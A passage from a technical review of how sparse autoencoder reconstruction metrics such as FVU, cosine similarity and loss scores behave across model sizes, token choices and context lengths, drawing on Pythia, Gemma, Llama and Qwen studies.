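Fixed PCA's error doubles from the 70M model to the 1.4B model, as does the SAE's. The SAE's error is about 35% of fixed PCA's in the three smaller models and 38% in the largest. The SAE improves relative to adaptive PCA, going from 55% of its error to 44%. So the SAE has roughly kept up with a simple method that uses the same number of coefficients, while activations have become harder to describe with 64 numbers.

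Features that the SAE uses to represent PC1 don't explain the rise either. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations and trained more SAEs on what remained. These left 11.2% of the content variance unexplained in Pythia-70M and 22.3% in Pythia-1.4B, almost the same as before.

PCA can't distinguish between a budget that is too small for a wider vector and activations that carry more information. An experiment on GPT-2 gives a rough idea of the first effect because it changes only k. Content FVU rose from 11.3% at k = 128 to 14.9% at k = 64 and 18.3% at k = 32, so dividing k by four raised the error by 62%.

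From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, the ratio of k to the activation's width also falls to a quarter, and the error rises by 101%. If Pythia responds to k as GPT-2 does, the fixed k accounts for more than half of that increase. This estimate is weak because it relies on a single small model, but worse SAEs are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### Three Pythia sizes and four metrics

Obiohagwu's research log of February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, compares R² with metrics that don't divide by the variance. Obiohagwu trained each TopK SAE on 10 million tokens, with 32 features per coordinate. The main sweep covers Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M at three depths and six values of k, from 8 to 256. A second sweep adds Pythia-160M, at middle depth only and with k no higher than 64. The test text was about 51,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text.

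These are the middle-layer results from the second sweep at k = 8:

| Model | R² | Cosine similarity | Relative error norm | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 | 0.331 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.269 |

The loss score is one minus the relative loss increase, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the SAE doubled the model's loss.

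R² improves with each increase in model size, but cosine similarity and the relative error norm are best for the 160M SAE and worst for the 410M SAE. R² doesn't reflect this decline because variance per token grows 18-fold, as described earlier. At k = 64, R² also rises with size, from 0.922 to 0.951 to 0.979, while cosine similarity falls from 0.944 to 0.934 to 0.901.

Obiohagwu did not compute content FVU, but the log contains enough information for an estimate. It includes the participation ratio of the activations,

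PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and it equals the number of coordinates when every direction has the same variance. At the middle layer it was 3.96 in Pythia-70M and 1.18 in Pythia-410M.

The first value implies that PC1 holds at most 50% of the variance, and the second implies that it holds about 92%. If these SAEs also rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, content FVU at k = 8 rises from at most 39% in the 70M model to about 49% in the 410M model, while FVU falls from 19% to 4%. That assumption is less safe with 8 active features than with 64, but the estimate still agrees with Delisle and Tan's series, in which the larger model has the better R² and the worse content error.

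The 50% is well below the 82% that Delisle and Tan measured at the same layer of Pythia-70M. Their passages were shorter and so contained a higher proportion of first tokens, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Does the larger model's loss suffer more?

Obiohagwu also argues that scaling from 70M to 410M makes the SAE damage the model's predictions more, but this claim has much weaker support than the one about R². In the main sweep's middle-layer results, the loss score is lower for the 410M model at all six values of k, by 0.106 at k = 8 and by between 0.017 and 0.068 at the others.

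The scores are noisy. At k = 8 in the three-model sweep, the 95% interval runs from 0.232 to 0.478 for the 70M model and from 0.094 to 0.404 for the 410M model. Every pair of intervals overlaps at every k in that sweep. Overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, particularly if both were tested on the same sequences. But the intervals reflect only the choice of test text, not variation between training runs, because Obiohagwu trained only one SAE per setting. The log describes the consistent sign across six values of k as its best evidence. However, those six comparisons use the same two models and the same small training budget, so any bias from the budget would affect all of them.

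At the late depth, some of the intervals for the 70M and 410M models don't overlap, but the 70M activations at that depth come from the model's final layer, while the 410M activations come from layer 20 of 24.

Training length has a larger effect than model size. When Obiohagwu trained the 70M SAE on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million, its score at k = 8 rose from 0.340 to 0.670, a gain about three times the gap between the two models. There was no matching run for the 410M model at k = 8. At k = 32, Obiohagwu retrained both SAEs on 100 million tokens:

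| Model | Score, 10M tokens | Score, 100M tokens | Features in use, 10M tokens (%) | Features in use, 100M tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.731 | 0.898 | 61.7 | 94.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.714 | 0.920 | 50.1 | 94.1 |

With more training, the 410M model comes out ahead. According to the log, the earlier order was at least partly a result of undertraining. Undertraining explains the R² result less well. After 50 million tokens, the 70M SAE reached an R² of 0.863 at k = 8, still far below the 0.961 that a 410M SAE reached with a fifth of the training.

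Another weakness of the score, noted in the log, is that it penalizes models with a lower intact loss, as any relative loss increase does. Multiplying one minus the score by the intact loss gives the loss increase in nats.

The log doesn't list the intact losses, but Delisle and Tan measured them on Wikipedia text: 4.54 nats for Pythia-70M, 3.95 for Pythia-160M and 3.19 for Pythia-1.4B. Interpolating on the logarithm of the parameter count gives about 3.62 for Pythia-410M. With those values, the scores from the three-model sweep convert to the following loss increases:

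| k | Pythia-70M (nats) | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.85 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 1.91 | 1.83 | 1.70 |
| 32 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The sign does not survive. In nats, the 410M model loses less than the 70M model at every k.

These are estimates, because the scores come from the Pile and the losses from Wikipedia, but only the ratio of the two models' intact losses affects which model has the larger increase. At k = 8, the 410M model has the larger increase only if its intact loss is more than 86% of the 70M model's. At the other values of k, the threshold is between 88% and 98%. On Wikipedia text, the 160M model's loss is 87% of the 70M model's, and the 1.4B model's is 70%. Even at k = 8, the claim in the log would hold in nats only if the 410M model were at most slightly better than the 160M model. Nats may also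 not be the right unit for comparing models of different strength.

### What to hold equal across sizes

Comparing SAEs across model sizes involves at least four choices: dictionary width, number of active features, amount of training and layer. The same value for a setting doesn't always have the same effect in models of different sizes.

Dictionary width is the easiest to match. Delisle and Tan kept the number of features per coordinate the same at every size, as did Obiohagwu. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, does the same, with 16 features per coordinate for all its dense models, from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues instead offer the same absolute widths, such as 16,000 and 256,000 features, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A user who picks the same width for each model gets fewer features per coordinate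 in the larger models. That would matter because in GPT-2, halving the width raised Delisle and Tan's content FVU from 14.9% to 17.6%, and doubling the width lowered the FVU to 13.1%.

Most projects leave k fixed. *Qwen-Scope* sets it to 50 or 100 while the activation grows from 2,048 to 5,120 coordinates, and Gemma Scope 2 uses the same L0 targets at every size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead raises k with the activation's width across four Llama and Qwen models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so that k stays a comparable fraction of the model's capacity. Its results don't establish how reconstruction changes with size, because the models predict text better with the SAE in place than without it, and a more accurate copy of the activation would not cause that improvement.

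One argument for using the same k, the number of active features per token, at every model size is that a person can read only so many features for a token, whatever the model's width. On that view, the comparison is fair and the extra error in larger models is a real shortcoming. But if larger models represent more features at once, a fixed k forces the SAE to omit some of them, and the error then reflects the limit on k more than the quality of the dictionary.

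The only direct evidence here on how k should grow comes from Obiohagwu's log. To reach a loss score of 0.90 at the middle layer, the 70M model needed k of about 117 and the 410M model about 188, a 1.6-fold increase while the activation's width doubled. Across two depths and two target scores, the increase ranged from 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold. Keeping k fixed would therefore have been too strict for the larger model, and scaling it in proportion to width would have been too generous. The same undertraining affects these figures, so the true growth could be smaller.

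SAEs of different widths may not be equally close to convergence after training on the same number of tokens. Delisle and Tan trained every SAE on the same 5 million tokens for 20,000 steps. The largest Pythia dictionary has eight times as many features as the smallest, and its encoder and decoder matrices have 64 times as many weights. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error levels off grows roughly as the 0.6 power of dictionary width in GPT-2 and the 0.65 power in GPT-4. By that rule, an eightfold wider dictionary needs 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens.

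Delisle and Tan's feature counts suggest that the larger SAEs may be less fully trained. In Pythia-70M, 98% of the features fired on more than about one token in a thousand, compared with 80% in Pythia-1.4B and 56% in Pythia-6.9B. Part of that decline is automatic, because when 64 active features are spread over a larger dictionary, each fires less often on average. Undertraining could still account for some of the rise in content FVU that the fixed k doesn't explain.

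Relative depth is hard to match exactly in small models. Delisle and Tan number layers from 0, so their layer 3 output in Pythia-70M comes after four of the model's six layers, or 67% of the way through. Their layer 16 output in Pythia-6.9B comes after 17 of 32 layers, or 53%. Comparisons across model sizes are easier with McDougall and colleagues' more detailed sets of SAEs, for which they chose layers at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth.

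### Scaling studies across model sizes

In the earliest systematic study, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same normalized error. The error also fell more slowly in larger models as the dictionary grew. They compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, keeping k at 32 and taking activations five-sixths of the way through each model.

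The exponent α in a power law describes how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. If error is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of features, doubling n multiplies the error by 2^(−α). Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 at k = 32 gives an α of about 0.16, so each doubling cuts the part of the error that more features can reduce by roughly 11%. Larger models in the series had smaller exponents.

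Massive activations distort Gao and colleagues' normalized error less than they distort FVU on raw activations, because Gao and colleagues first scaled every activation to the same length. Delisle and Tan confirmed this for one of OpenAI's released GPT-2 SAEs. Its content FVU was 10.9 times its FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times its FVU on the scaled ones. Gao and colleagues' result therefore agrees with the rise in content FVU within Pythia and contradicts the impression that raw FVU gives. But it has the same weakness as the Pythia series, because k stayed at 32 while the models grew.

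A later comparison, *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), reports the opposite, that reconstruction improves with model size. It uses three existing SAEs, for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The models come from three families, and the SAEs sit at layers 5, 11 and 19. The share of features active at once also differs by a factor of more than 100, from 0.00026% in Pythia to 0.03% in Gemma, and the paper attributes the trend to these differences in sparsity. Because all these factors vary along with size, the comparison can't show how size affects reconstruction.

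The largest recent study covers two model sizes but doesn't compare them directly. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with separate fits for each model. It divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, and dropped the most extreme tokens from the average because a few very long activations would otherwise have distorted it. The SAEs' training budgets varied with dictionary width, so the fits describe the SAEs that Google released rather than the best each width could achieve.

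Zaher and colleagues' results do show how much the exponent depends on depth. At k = 50, it starts high near the input, dips in the middle layers and peaks about five-sixths of the way through the model. A wider dictionary therefore helps relatively little in the middle layers, where most of the Pythia and Gemma comparisons take place. Zaher and colleagues link this pattern to how strongly the activations curve away from a flat surface. In Gemma-2-9B, a measure of this curvature explains 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers.

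At the five-sixths point, the exponents for both Gemma models are within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value Gao and colleagues' formula gives for GPT-4 at the same k. If larger models always had clearly worse exponents, GPT-4's should be well below a 2-billion-parameter model's. But the Gemma fits use a different kind of SAE, and they omit the error that no dictionary could remove, which makes their exponents look smaller than they are. The similarity is therefore only weak evidence against the trend Gao and colleagues found within one model family.

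## Does dividing by each activation's length solve the problem?

Dividing by each activation's length solves part of the problem. It stops a few tokens with very long activations from dominating the average, but a few large coordinates can still dominate the score within each token. Both effects vary between models, so the score can still change with model size even when the SAE is no better or worse.

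### Giving each token its own divisor

FVU adds up the squared errors of all tokens before dividing. Write Eᵢ for token i's squared error, Dᵢ for its squared distance from the mean, and rᵢ = Eᵢ/Dᵢ for the fraction of that token left unexplained. Then

FVU = Σ Eᵢ / Σ Dᵢ = Σ Dᵢrᵢ / Σ Dᵢ

FVU is therefore a weighted average of the fractions rᵢ, in which each token's weight is its squared distance from the mean. In the earlier illustration, 1.4% of tokens had a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, and the other directions had a total variance of 4,000. Those tokens carry about 96% of the weight, compared with 1.4% if every token counted equally.

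Scaling each activation to length 1 almost closed the gap between FVU and content FVU for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 instead multiplies all activations at a site by one constant, which doesn't narrow the gap. Delisle and Tan found that the median content FVU of its SAEs on Gemma 3 1B was still 2.1 times FVU.

Per-token scaling mostly changes the measurement rather than the SAE. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations scaled to length 1, then restored the original lengths before measuring the error. Content FVU was 13.8% in GPT-2 and 22.2% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 13.7% and 22.1% for ordinary training. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they tried the version that Gao and colleagues use, which also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, and content FVU rose from 32% to 47%.

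### Two definitions of FVU

Some software already divides token by token and calls the result FVU. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who posts as StefanHex, drew attention to this in a forum post that compares two formulas:

Ratio of averages = Σ Eᵢ / Σ Dᵢ

Average of ratios = (1/N) Σ (Eᵢ / Dᵢ)

The first is the standard FVU. According to the post, SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for training and evaluating SAEs, used the second. One reader replied that the SAELens code appeared to sum the errors and the distances separately before dividing. StefanHex answered that the code sums over the coordinates of one vector, divides, and only then averages over tokens.

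The two formulas can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Suppose three tokens have one-coordinate activations of 51, 59 and 40, so the mean is 50. SAE 1 is off by 1 on every token. SAE 2 reconstructs the first activation exactly and is off by 3 on the other two.

| Token | x | Squared distance from mean | Squared error, SAE 1 | Ratio, SAE 1 | Squared error, SAE 2 | Ratio, SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
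| 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 59 | 81 | 1 | 0.012 | 9 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 9 | 0.090 |

The ratio of averages is 3/182 = 0.016 for SAE 1 and 18/182 = 0.099 for SAE 2, so SAE 1 looks six times better. But the average of ratios is 0.341 for SAE 1 and 0.067 for SAE 2, so SAE 2 looks five times better.

Almost all of SAE 1's bad score under the second formula comes from the first token, whose activation is close to the mean. Another reader objected that the formula's denominators can easily be zero or nearly zero, and suspected a bug. If the first two activations were 50.1 and 59.9, the mean would still be 50, but SAE 1's average of ratios would rise to 33 with the same errors, while its ratio of averages would barely change. Such cases should be rare in real models, because a token's squared distance from the mean is summed over hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

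The two definitions give the same number when the unexplained fraction is unrelated to a token's distance from the mean. StefanHex found them roughly proportional across a set of SAEs, so SAEs at the same layer would rank similarly under either one. But the constant of proportionality differed between layers 3 and 4. It probably differs between models too, in which case no fixed factor converts one definition into the other.

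StefanHex mixed the two definitions in an earlier comment. He compared his own ratio of averages for a clustering method, which represents each activation by the centre of its cluster, with SAEBench's scores for SAEs. Clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which SAEs matched only with more than 100 active features per token. StefanHex later corrected the comparison, and he credits Josh Engels with pointing out the difference between the definitions.

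Dividing by each token's own distance from the mean doesn't fully remove the influence of long tokens, because they also move the mean. In the illustration above, the mean of the large coordinate is 0.014 × 3,000 = 42. Every ordinary token is zero in that coordinate, which adds 42² = 1,764 to a squared distance from the mean that would otherwise be about 4,000. An SAE that reproduces the zero exactly scores about 31% lower (better) on every ordinary token as a result. Dividing by distance from zero avoids this, but makes the score depend on any constant shift in the activations.

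It can be hard to tell which formula a published score uses. StefanHex wrote that he had contacted the SAEBench team about changing the formula or offering both. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) follows SAEBench's metrics and gives the formula for the ratio of averages, but describes the score as "computed per token and aggregated", which sounds like the average of ratios. Anyone comparing explained variance across papers needs to check the code, including its version.

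### Large coordinates within a token

Dividing each token's error by the length of its own activation still leaves that activation's large entries in the divisor. Take the LLaMA-2-7B activation described earlier, with two entries of about 2,557 and −1,507, and suppose the other 4,094 entries each have a magnitude of 0.2. A reconstruction that copies the two large entries and sets the rest to zero has a relative error of 0.4% and a cosine similarity of 0.99999, even though it has lost all the information in the other 4,094 entries.

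If only a few tokens have such entries, they can't affect the average much. The problem is more serious when a coordinate is large at every token, as linguists studying cosine similarity found before SAEs were common. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens and found that it was very high in several language models, which suggested that their activations all pointed in nearly the same direction.

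Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to individual coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For example, u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101 ≈ 0.99, but removing the first coordinate reduces it to zero.

Averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens gives each coordinate's share of the total. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99%. In two older models that give each word the same vector in every context, no coordinate contributed more than about 11%.

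A large constant in one coordinate would raise every similarity without changing which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinates and checked how well similarities computed from the rest predicted the originals. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three.

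Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the models' predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the effect on predictions. Standardizing every coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity.

An SAE evaluation applies the same formula to an activation and its reconstruction instead of to two tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the dominant coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose a tool ignores its input and always outputs 180 in that coordinate and zero in the rest. If the dominant coordinate stays near its average, the tool has a cosine similarity of 0.993 and a relative error norm of 0.12. Its FVU is about 1, which is correct for a tool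 that explains nothing. In this case, dividing by length makes the tool look much better than dividing by the variance does.

More recent work suggests that how concentrated a model's variance is, not the model's size, determines when cosine similarity fails. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 ways of comparing sentence vectors on 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and scored each one by how well its ranking of sentence pairs matched reference labels, such as human similarity ratings. The best alternative to cosine similarity beat it by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation on the nine models whose variance was most concentrated, but by only 0.001 on the other ten.

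This gain had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the most variable coordinate. In GPT-2, that share was 41%, and two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Model size predicted the gain much less well. For example, among 7-billion-parameter models, the gain was 0.067 for Qwen2.5-7B but 0.004 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which was trained to produce vectors for cosine comparison.

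Parupudi also tested whether the dominant directions were responsible. Removing the top ten principal components from the nine concentrated models raised cosine similarity's rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the advantage of the alternatives by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%. Scaling every vector to length 1 barely changed it, as expected if the problem lies in the vectors' direction rather than their length. These experiments measured sentence similarity, so they don't show how far SAE scores would shift, but the same few directions can dominate both measures.

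### Does the model use an activation's length?

The main argument for scoring direction is that normalization removes an activation's length before each block processes it. An SAE that gets only the length wrong should therefore do less harm than one that gets the direction wrong by the same distance.

Naihin and Stambler tested this without an SAE. In Qwen3-8B, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different texts at each of three layers. They gave one token's activation the direction of the other's while keeping its own length, then gave it the other's length while keeping its own direction. Swapping directions changed the predicted probabilities 219 times as much as swapping lengths. The ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 across layers and increased with depth. Length matters more in early layers because later blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, and an output of a given size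 turns a short vector more than a long one.

The figure of 219 depends heavily on the kind of swap. Two random tokens often have similar lengths, so exchanging their lengths may change little, while exchanging their directions replaces nearly everything about them. In a second test, Naihin and Stambler multiplied a token's length by factors from 0.5 to 5 and compared the effect with that of a random direction. The random direction changed the output only 2.2 times as much at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Length therefore matters too, especially in early layers, though less than direction.

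They also tested whether the cosine or the inner product between an activation and a feature's direction better predicts the effect of removing that direction from the activation. The inner product grows with the activation's length, while the cosine does not. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. Part of its advantage in the later layers came from differences between tokens with long and short activations. When they compared only tokens with activations of similar length, the share of features for which the cosine was better fell to between 40% and 70%.

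The pattern reversed in models that use LayerNorm, an older normalization step that subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling the vector. In Pythia-2.8B, the figure fell from about 100% at layer 8 to 40% at layer 24. Naihin and Stambler suspect that the subtraction lets some information about length through, but did not test this directly. The argument for ignoring length is therefore weaker for the later layers of Pythia, the model family that provides much of the evidence on model size.

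Even with RMSNorm, the cosine similarity of two raw activations can differ from that of the inputs a block receives, because RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A coordinate that dominates the raw cosine may matter much less to the block, or vice versa. Naihin and Stambler suggest including these weights in the cosine, but leave this for future work.

### Equal explained variance, different errors on long tokens

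The standard SAE encoder scores a feature by the inner product of the activation x and the feature's encoder direction w:

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

A longer activation therefore raises the magnitude of every feature's score, even if its direction is the same. Naihin and Stambler replaced this with

score = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + c

where x is measured from the SAE's learned offset, and a, b and c are learned numbers. Setting a to 1 restores the inner product up to a constant factor, and setting it to 0 removes length from the score. Training could choose any value. With one a for all features, it settled at 0.26. With a separate a for each feature, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Some dependence on length helped, since a version without a or b explained only 0.9% of the variance and left 97% of its features unused.

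They trained the standard SAE and the cosine versions at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B on the same 500 million tokens, with 65,536 features and an average of 80 active per token. Overall explained variance was almost identical, but the best single feature of a cosine SAE identified labelled concepts more accurately (81%, compared with 67% for the standard SAE). They divided the test tokens into four equal groups by activation length and computed explained variance within each.

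| Tokens | Standard SAE | Cosine SAE, one a | Cosine SAE, a per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |

On the longest quarter of activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations themselves. A separately trained SAE from Karvonen and colleagues scored −136 on the same test, so the failure was not limited to a single training run.

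The −183.5 overstates the failure because its divisor is small. Naihin and Stambler divided each group's squared error by the variance within that group, which leaves out the distance between the group's mean and the overall mean. Suppose a group has three one-dimensional activations, 99, 100 and 101, and an SAE is off by 10 on each. The relative error is about 10%, but the mean squared error is 100 and the variance is 2/3, so explained variance is 1 − 150 = −149.

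The failure is still real, because a reconstruction 9.5 times as long as its target misses it by at least 8.5 times the target's length. Its squared error is therefore at least 72 times the target's squared length. If that ratio is typical of the group, dividing by squared length instead of variance would still give a score of −71 or lower.

Naihin and Stambler argue that the small divisor also explains how such a failure can coexist with an overall score of 0.77, but the figures are hard to reconcile. A score of 0.77 leaves 23% of the variance unexplained. Even if all of that error fell on the longest quarter, the average squared error there would be 0.23/0.25 = 0.92 times the overall variance. The overall variance can't exceed the average squared length in that quarter, so the error should be at most 0.92 times that squared length, not above 72 times. The overall and group scores probably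 come from different tokens or different ways of averaging.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would not detect the excess. The relative error norm would be at least 8.5. It is unclear how much the excess length harms the model's predictions. Loss recovered was 0.993 for the standard SAE and both cosine versions, but that metric's large divisor can hide differences.

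## How far do token choice and context length move the score?

Token choice and context length can each change the score enough to reverse a comparison between two models. Leaving out one token per text cuts the first principal component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, which makes the total variance that FVU divides by at least 28 times smaller. Longer texts have a similar but more gradual effect because a smaller share of their tokens have massive activations.

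### Leaving out the first token

Delisle and Tan ran up to 128 Wikipedia passages through each model, with a limit of 128 tokens per passage. They computed PC1's share at the middle layer three times: on all tokens, without the first position, and without both the first position and special tokens. The main special token is the start marker that some models expect before every text.

| Model | All tokens (%) | Without first position (%) | Also without special tokens (%) |
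|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

The models differ because their massive activations occur at different tokens. In GPT-2 and in Llama with its start marker, nearly all of them are at the first position. Qwen and Pythia also have them at later tokens, so PC1 stays dominant when the first token is dropped.

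In Gemma, the massive activations depend on the start marker itself. Without it, PC1 explains only 9% of the variance, so the first ordinary word doesn't take over the marker's role. In Llama, PC1 stays dominant without the marker, even after the first token is removed, presumably because the model then forms massive activations at later tokens.

Gemma's middle figure, 66.7%, is probably caused by padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. If the padding comes before the text, the start marker is no longer in the first position, so dropping that position doesn't remove the marker.

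Running a model with the start marker and then ignoring that token is different from never adding it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the first approach for Gemma-2-2B. It adds the marker to each document, cuts the document at 1,024 tokens, and excludes the marker and any padding from the data.

Suppose that one SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and another for Pythia-1.4B both reconstruct PC1 perfectly and leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. On all tokens, Llama's SAE looks slightly better, with an FVU of 0.7% compared with 0.9% for Pythia's. Without the first position, and with the same 20% error, Llama's SAE looks more than ten times worse, with an FVU of 19.4% compared with 1.7%.

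Even in Qwen, where the variance outside PC1 rises only from 0.13% to 0.32% of the total, the same content error would give an FVU about 2.5 times as high.

### Leaving out long activations

Another way to choose tokens is by the length of their activations. Delisle and Tan scored their ordinary SAEs on all tokens, then only on tokens whose activations were less than ten times the median distance from the mean.

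| Model | FVU, all tokens (%) | FVU, below cutoff (%) | Content FVU, all tokens (%) | Content FVU, below cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 12.9 | 22.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 1.4 | 32.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

The cutoff raises FVU about 4-fold in Gemma, 14-fold in Pythia, 22-fold in GPT-2 and 34-fold in Qwen. Content FVU barely changes except in Qwen, where it falls by about a seventh. Pythia's FVU is about a fifth of Gemma's on all tokens, but about three quarters of it below the cutoff.

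FVU stays below content FVU even after the long activations are removed. One likely reason is that Delisle and Tan still measured distances from the mean of all training activations, including the long ones. GPT-2's FVU below the cutoff is 31% lower than its content FVU, the same reduction that a shifted mean caused in the earlier illustration. Anyone who leaves tokens out should therefore also recompute the mean.

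### Longer texts dilute the massive activations

Delisle and Tan also tested a publicly released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features and k = 32. They scored it on 100,000 tokens at each of three context lengths.

| Context length (tokens) | First tokens per 100,000 | PC1's share (%) | FVU (%) | Content FVU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 789 | 87.6 | 2.4 | 19.4 |
| 512 | 205 | 66.6 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
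| 2,049 | about 49 | 33.0 | 11.9 | 17.8 |

FVU becomes five times worse, while content FVU improves slightly. The model processes each piece of text separately, so every piece has a first token, even if it begins in the middle of an article. Splitting the same text into shorter pieces therefore creates more first tokens.

At 128 tokens, the variance along PC1 is 7.1 times the variance in all other directions combined. The ratio falls to 2.0 at 512 tokens and 0.49 at 2,049. Each fourfold increase in length divides the ratio by roughly four, as expected if every piece contained about the same number of massive activations.

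First tokens account for only part of the effect. Without them, PC1 still explains 80% of the variance at 128 tokens, and FVU rises only to 4.0%. A few special tokens can also affect the score. At 2,049 tokens, leaving out the 22 markers that separate documents raises FVU from 11.9% to 12.2%.

A stated context length can mislead if most texts are shorter. In the first table, PC1's share for the same layer of Pythia-160M was 92.4%. The limit there was also 128 tokens, but the passages averaged only about 77. Multiplying the ratio of 7.1 by 128/77 predicts a share of 92.2%, close to the measured value. Raising the limit to 512 tokens lowered the share only to 91.1%, because the average passage was still about 102 tokens.

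Context length can also change the reconstruction error itself. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error on the residual stream at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B rises rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens, then more slowly before it levels off. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on texts of up to 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55.

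These results differ in direction from the Pythia test, where content FVU fell by 8% between the shortest and longest contexts. Except for those at the first few tokens of a text, these changes are small compared with the fivefold rise in FVU.

### Five releases and their conventions

Delisle and Tan compared total and content FVU for several public SAE releases. They used Wikipedia text in 128-token contexts. For the two Gemma releases and Llama Scope, they left out start, end and padding tokens, as those projects do. The conventions in the table come from the projects' own reports.

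| Release | Tokens left out | Input scaling | Content FVU ÷ FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Start, end and padding | One constant per site | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Start, end and padding | One constant per site | 1.35–2.20 |
| Llama Scope | Start and end | One constant per site | 1.02–1.06 |
| Qwen-Scope | Extremely long activations, cutoff not given | None listed | 4.0–220 on all tokens, 1.02–1.09 after filtering |
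| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | None listed | Each token scaled to length 1 | 1.03 |

Llama Scope's ratio is close to 1 because Llama Scope leaves out the start marker, where Llama has almost all its massive activations. OpenAI's ratio is low because of the per-token scaling described earlier. Gao and colleagues consider the lower weight of first tokens one of the scaling's main effects, which matters in their contexts of only 64 tokens. The data evidently still included first tokens, since the SAEs consistently learned a feature that activates most strongly at the first position.

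Scaling by one constant leaves FVU unchanged. The formula in *Llama Scope* does this, using a single factor based on the average input length, but the text describes it as normalizing the input to a fixed length, which is easy to mistake for OpenAI's method.

*Llama Scope* also defines "explained variance" differently:

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

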